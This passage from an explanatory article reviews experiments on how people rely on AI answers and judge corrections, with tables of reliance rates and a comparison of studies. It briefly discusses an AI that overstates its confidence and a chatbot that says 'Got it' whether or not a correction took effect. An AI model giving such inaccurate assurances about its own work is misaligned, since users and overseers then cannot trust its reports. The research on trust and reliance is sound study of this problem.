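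| Share who adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation | Chatbot right in the first four | Chatbot wrong in the first four |
|---|---|---|
| **Student unsure, saw the right answers** | 95% | 61% |
| **Student unsure, did not see them** | 90% | 89% |
| **Student sure and right, saw the right answers** | 67% | 21% |
| **Student sure and right, did not see them** | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments. The last two come from a third experiment, in which the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to see the right answers or not, and to have a conversation or read a one-line hint. Those two rows cover only the students who had a conversation.

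When students didn't have the right answers, the chatbot's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. Reliance started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes. In the second experiment, students who had talked to the good chatbot said it was wrong less often than students who had talked to the bad one, but both groups followed their chatbot equally. People's opinion of a system's reliability therefore doesn't necessarily change how they use its answers.

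The third row shows that even well-founded trust can lead people into error. The chatbot was always wrong in that last conversation, so two-thirds of the students who had seen it be right four times gave up a correct answer. A correction that works could similarly lead people to accept the AI's remaining errors, though Jones and colleagues didn't study corrections.

Some corrections are easy to check, because anyone can see whether a report uses feet or metres. But if the engineer had corrected a method of estimating loads, the next report would look equally plausible whether or not the assistant had learned from the correction. Judging by these results, using the assistant for longer wouldn't help the engineer find out, unless someone checked its estimates against measurements.

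People can even learn to discount a system's own statements if they get prompt feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people used an AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right, and after each of 50 trials they learned whether it was. When the AI overstated its confidence, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of that group never really learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

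A chatbot that always says "Got it" resembles the overconfident AI, so users might learn to discount its assurances if they quickly saw which corrections had lasted. They might find it much harder to recognise a correction that had made the system worse, because that also goes against what people expect. Both points are inferences. Li and Steyvers gave people an answer within seconds, but the effect of a correction may not show for weeks.

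### Trust, reliance and checking

The experiments measured different things, and none of them counted how many outputs people chose to inspect.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Whether an update brought new errors | Reliance: accepting the AI's answer or having the right one computed |
| Pareek and colleagues | The message after a run of errors | Stated trust |
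| Berger and colleagues | Whether the adviser was human, familiar and able to learn | Reliance on its forecasts |
| Biswas and colleagues | The AI's accuracy on each task | Stated beliefs, and reliance when people let the AI answer |
| Jones and colleagues | The chatbot's record and whether people saw the right answers | Reliance when people changed their answers, and ratings of the chatbot |
| Li and Steyvers | How the AI's confidence related to its accuracy | Judgements of whether the AI was right |

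Bansal and colleagues come closest to measuring whether people check the AI, because their workers could pass up a reward to be sure of the right answer. Pareek and colleagues also recorded whether people agreed with the AI in each trial, but tested the messages' effect only on stated trust. So the update notice may have changed what people said about the AI more than what they did.

None of these studies manipulated what people believed about a correction they themselves had given. Honeycutt and colleagues' 2026 experiment with faces tried to, by telling only some people that the system was updating. But the message may not have convinced them, and the researchers didn't measure how much people checked the system.

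Solomon and colleagues' gridworld experiment measured what people did after correcting an agent, including whether they let it play for their bonus. But the agent changed after every round of corrections, so the experiment couldn't show whether people become less careful about an error they wrongly believe is fixed.
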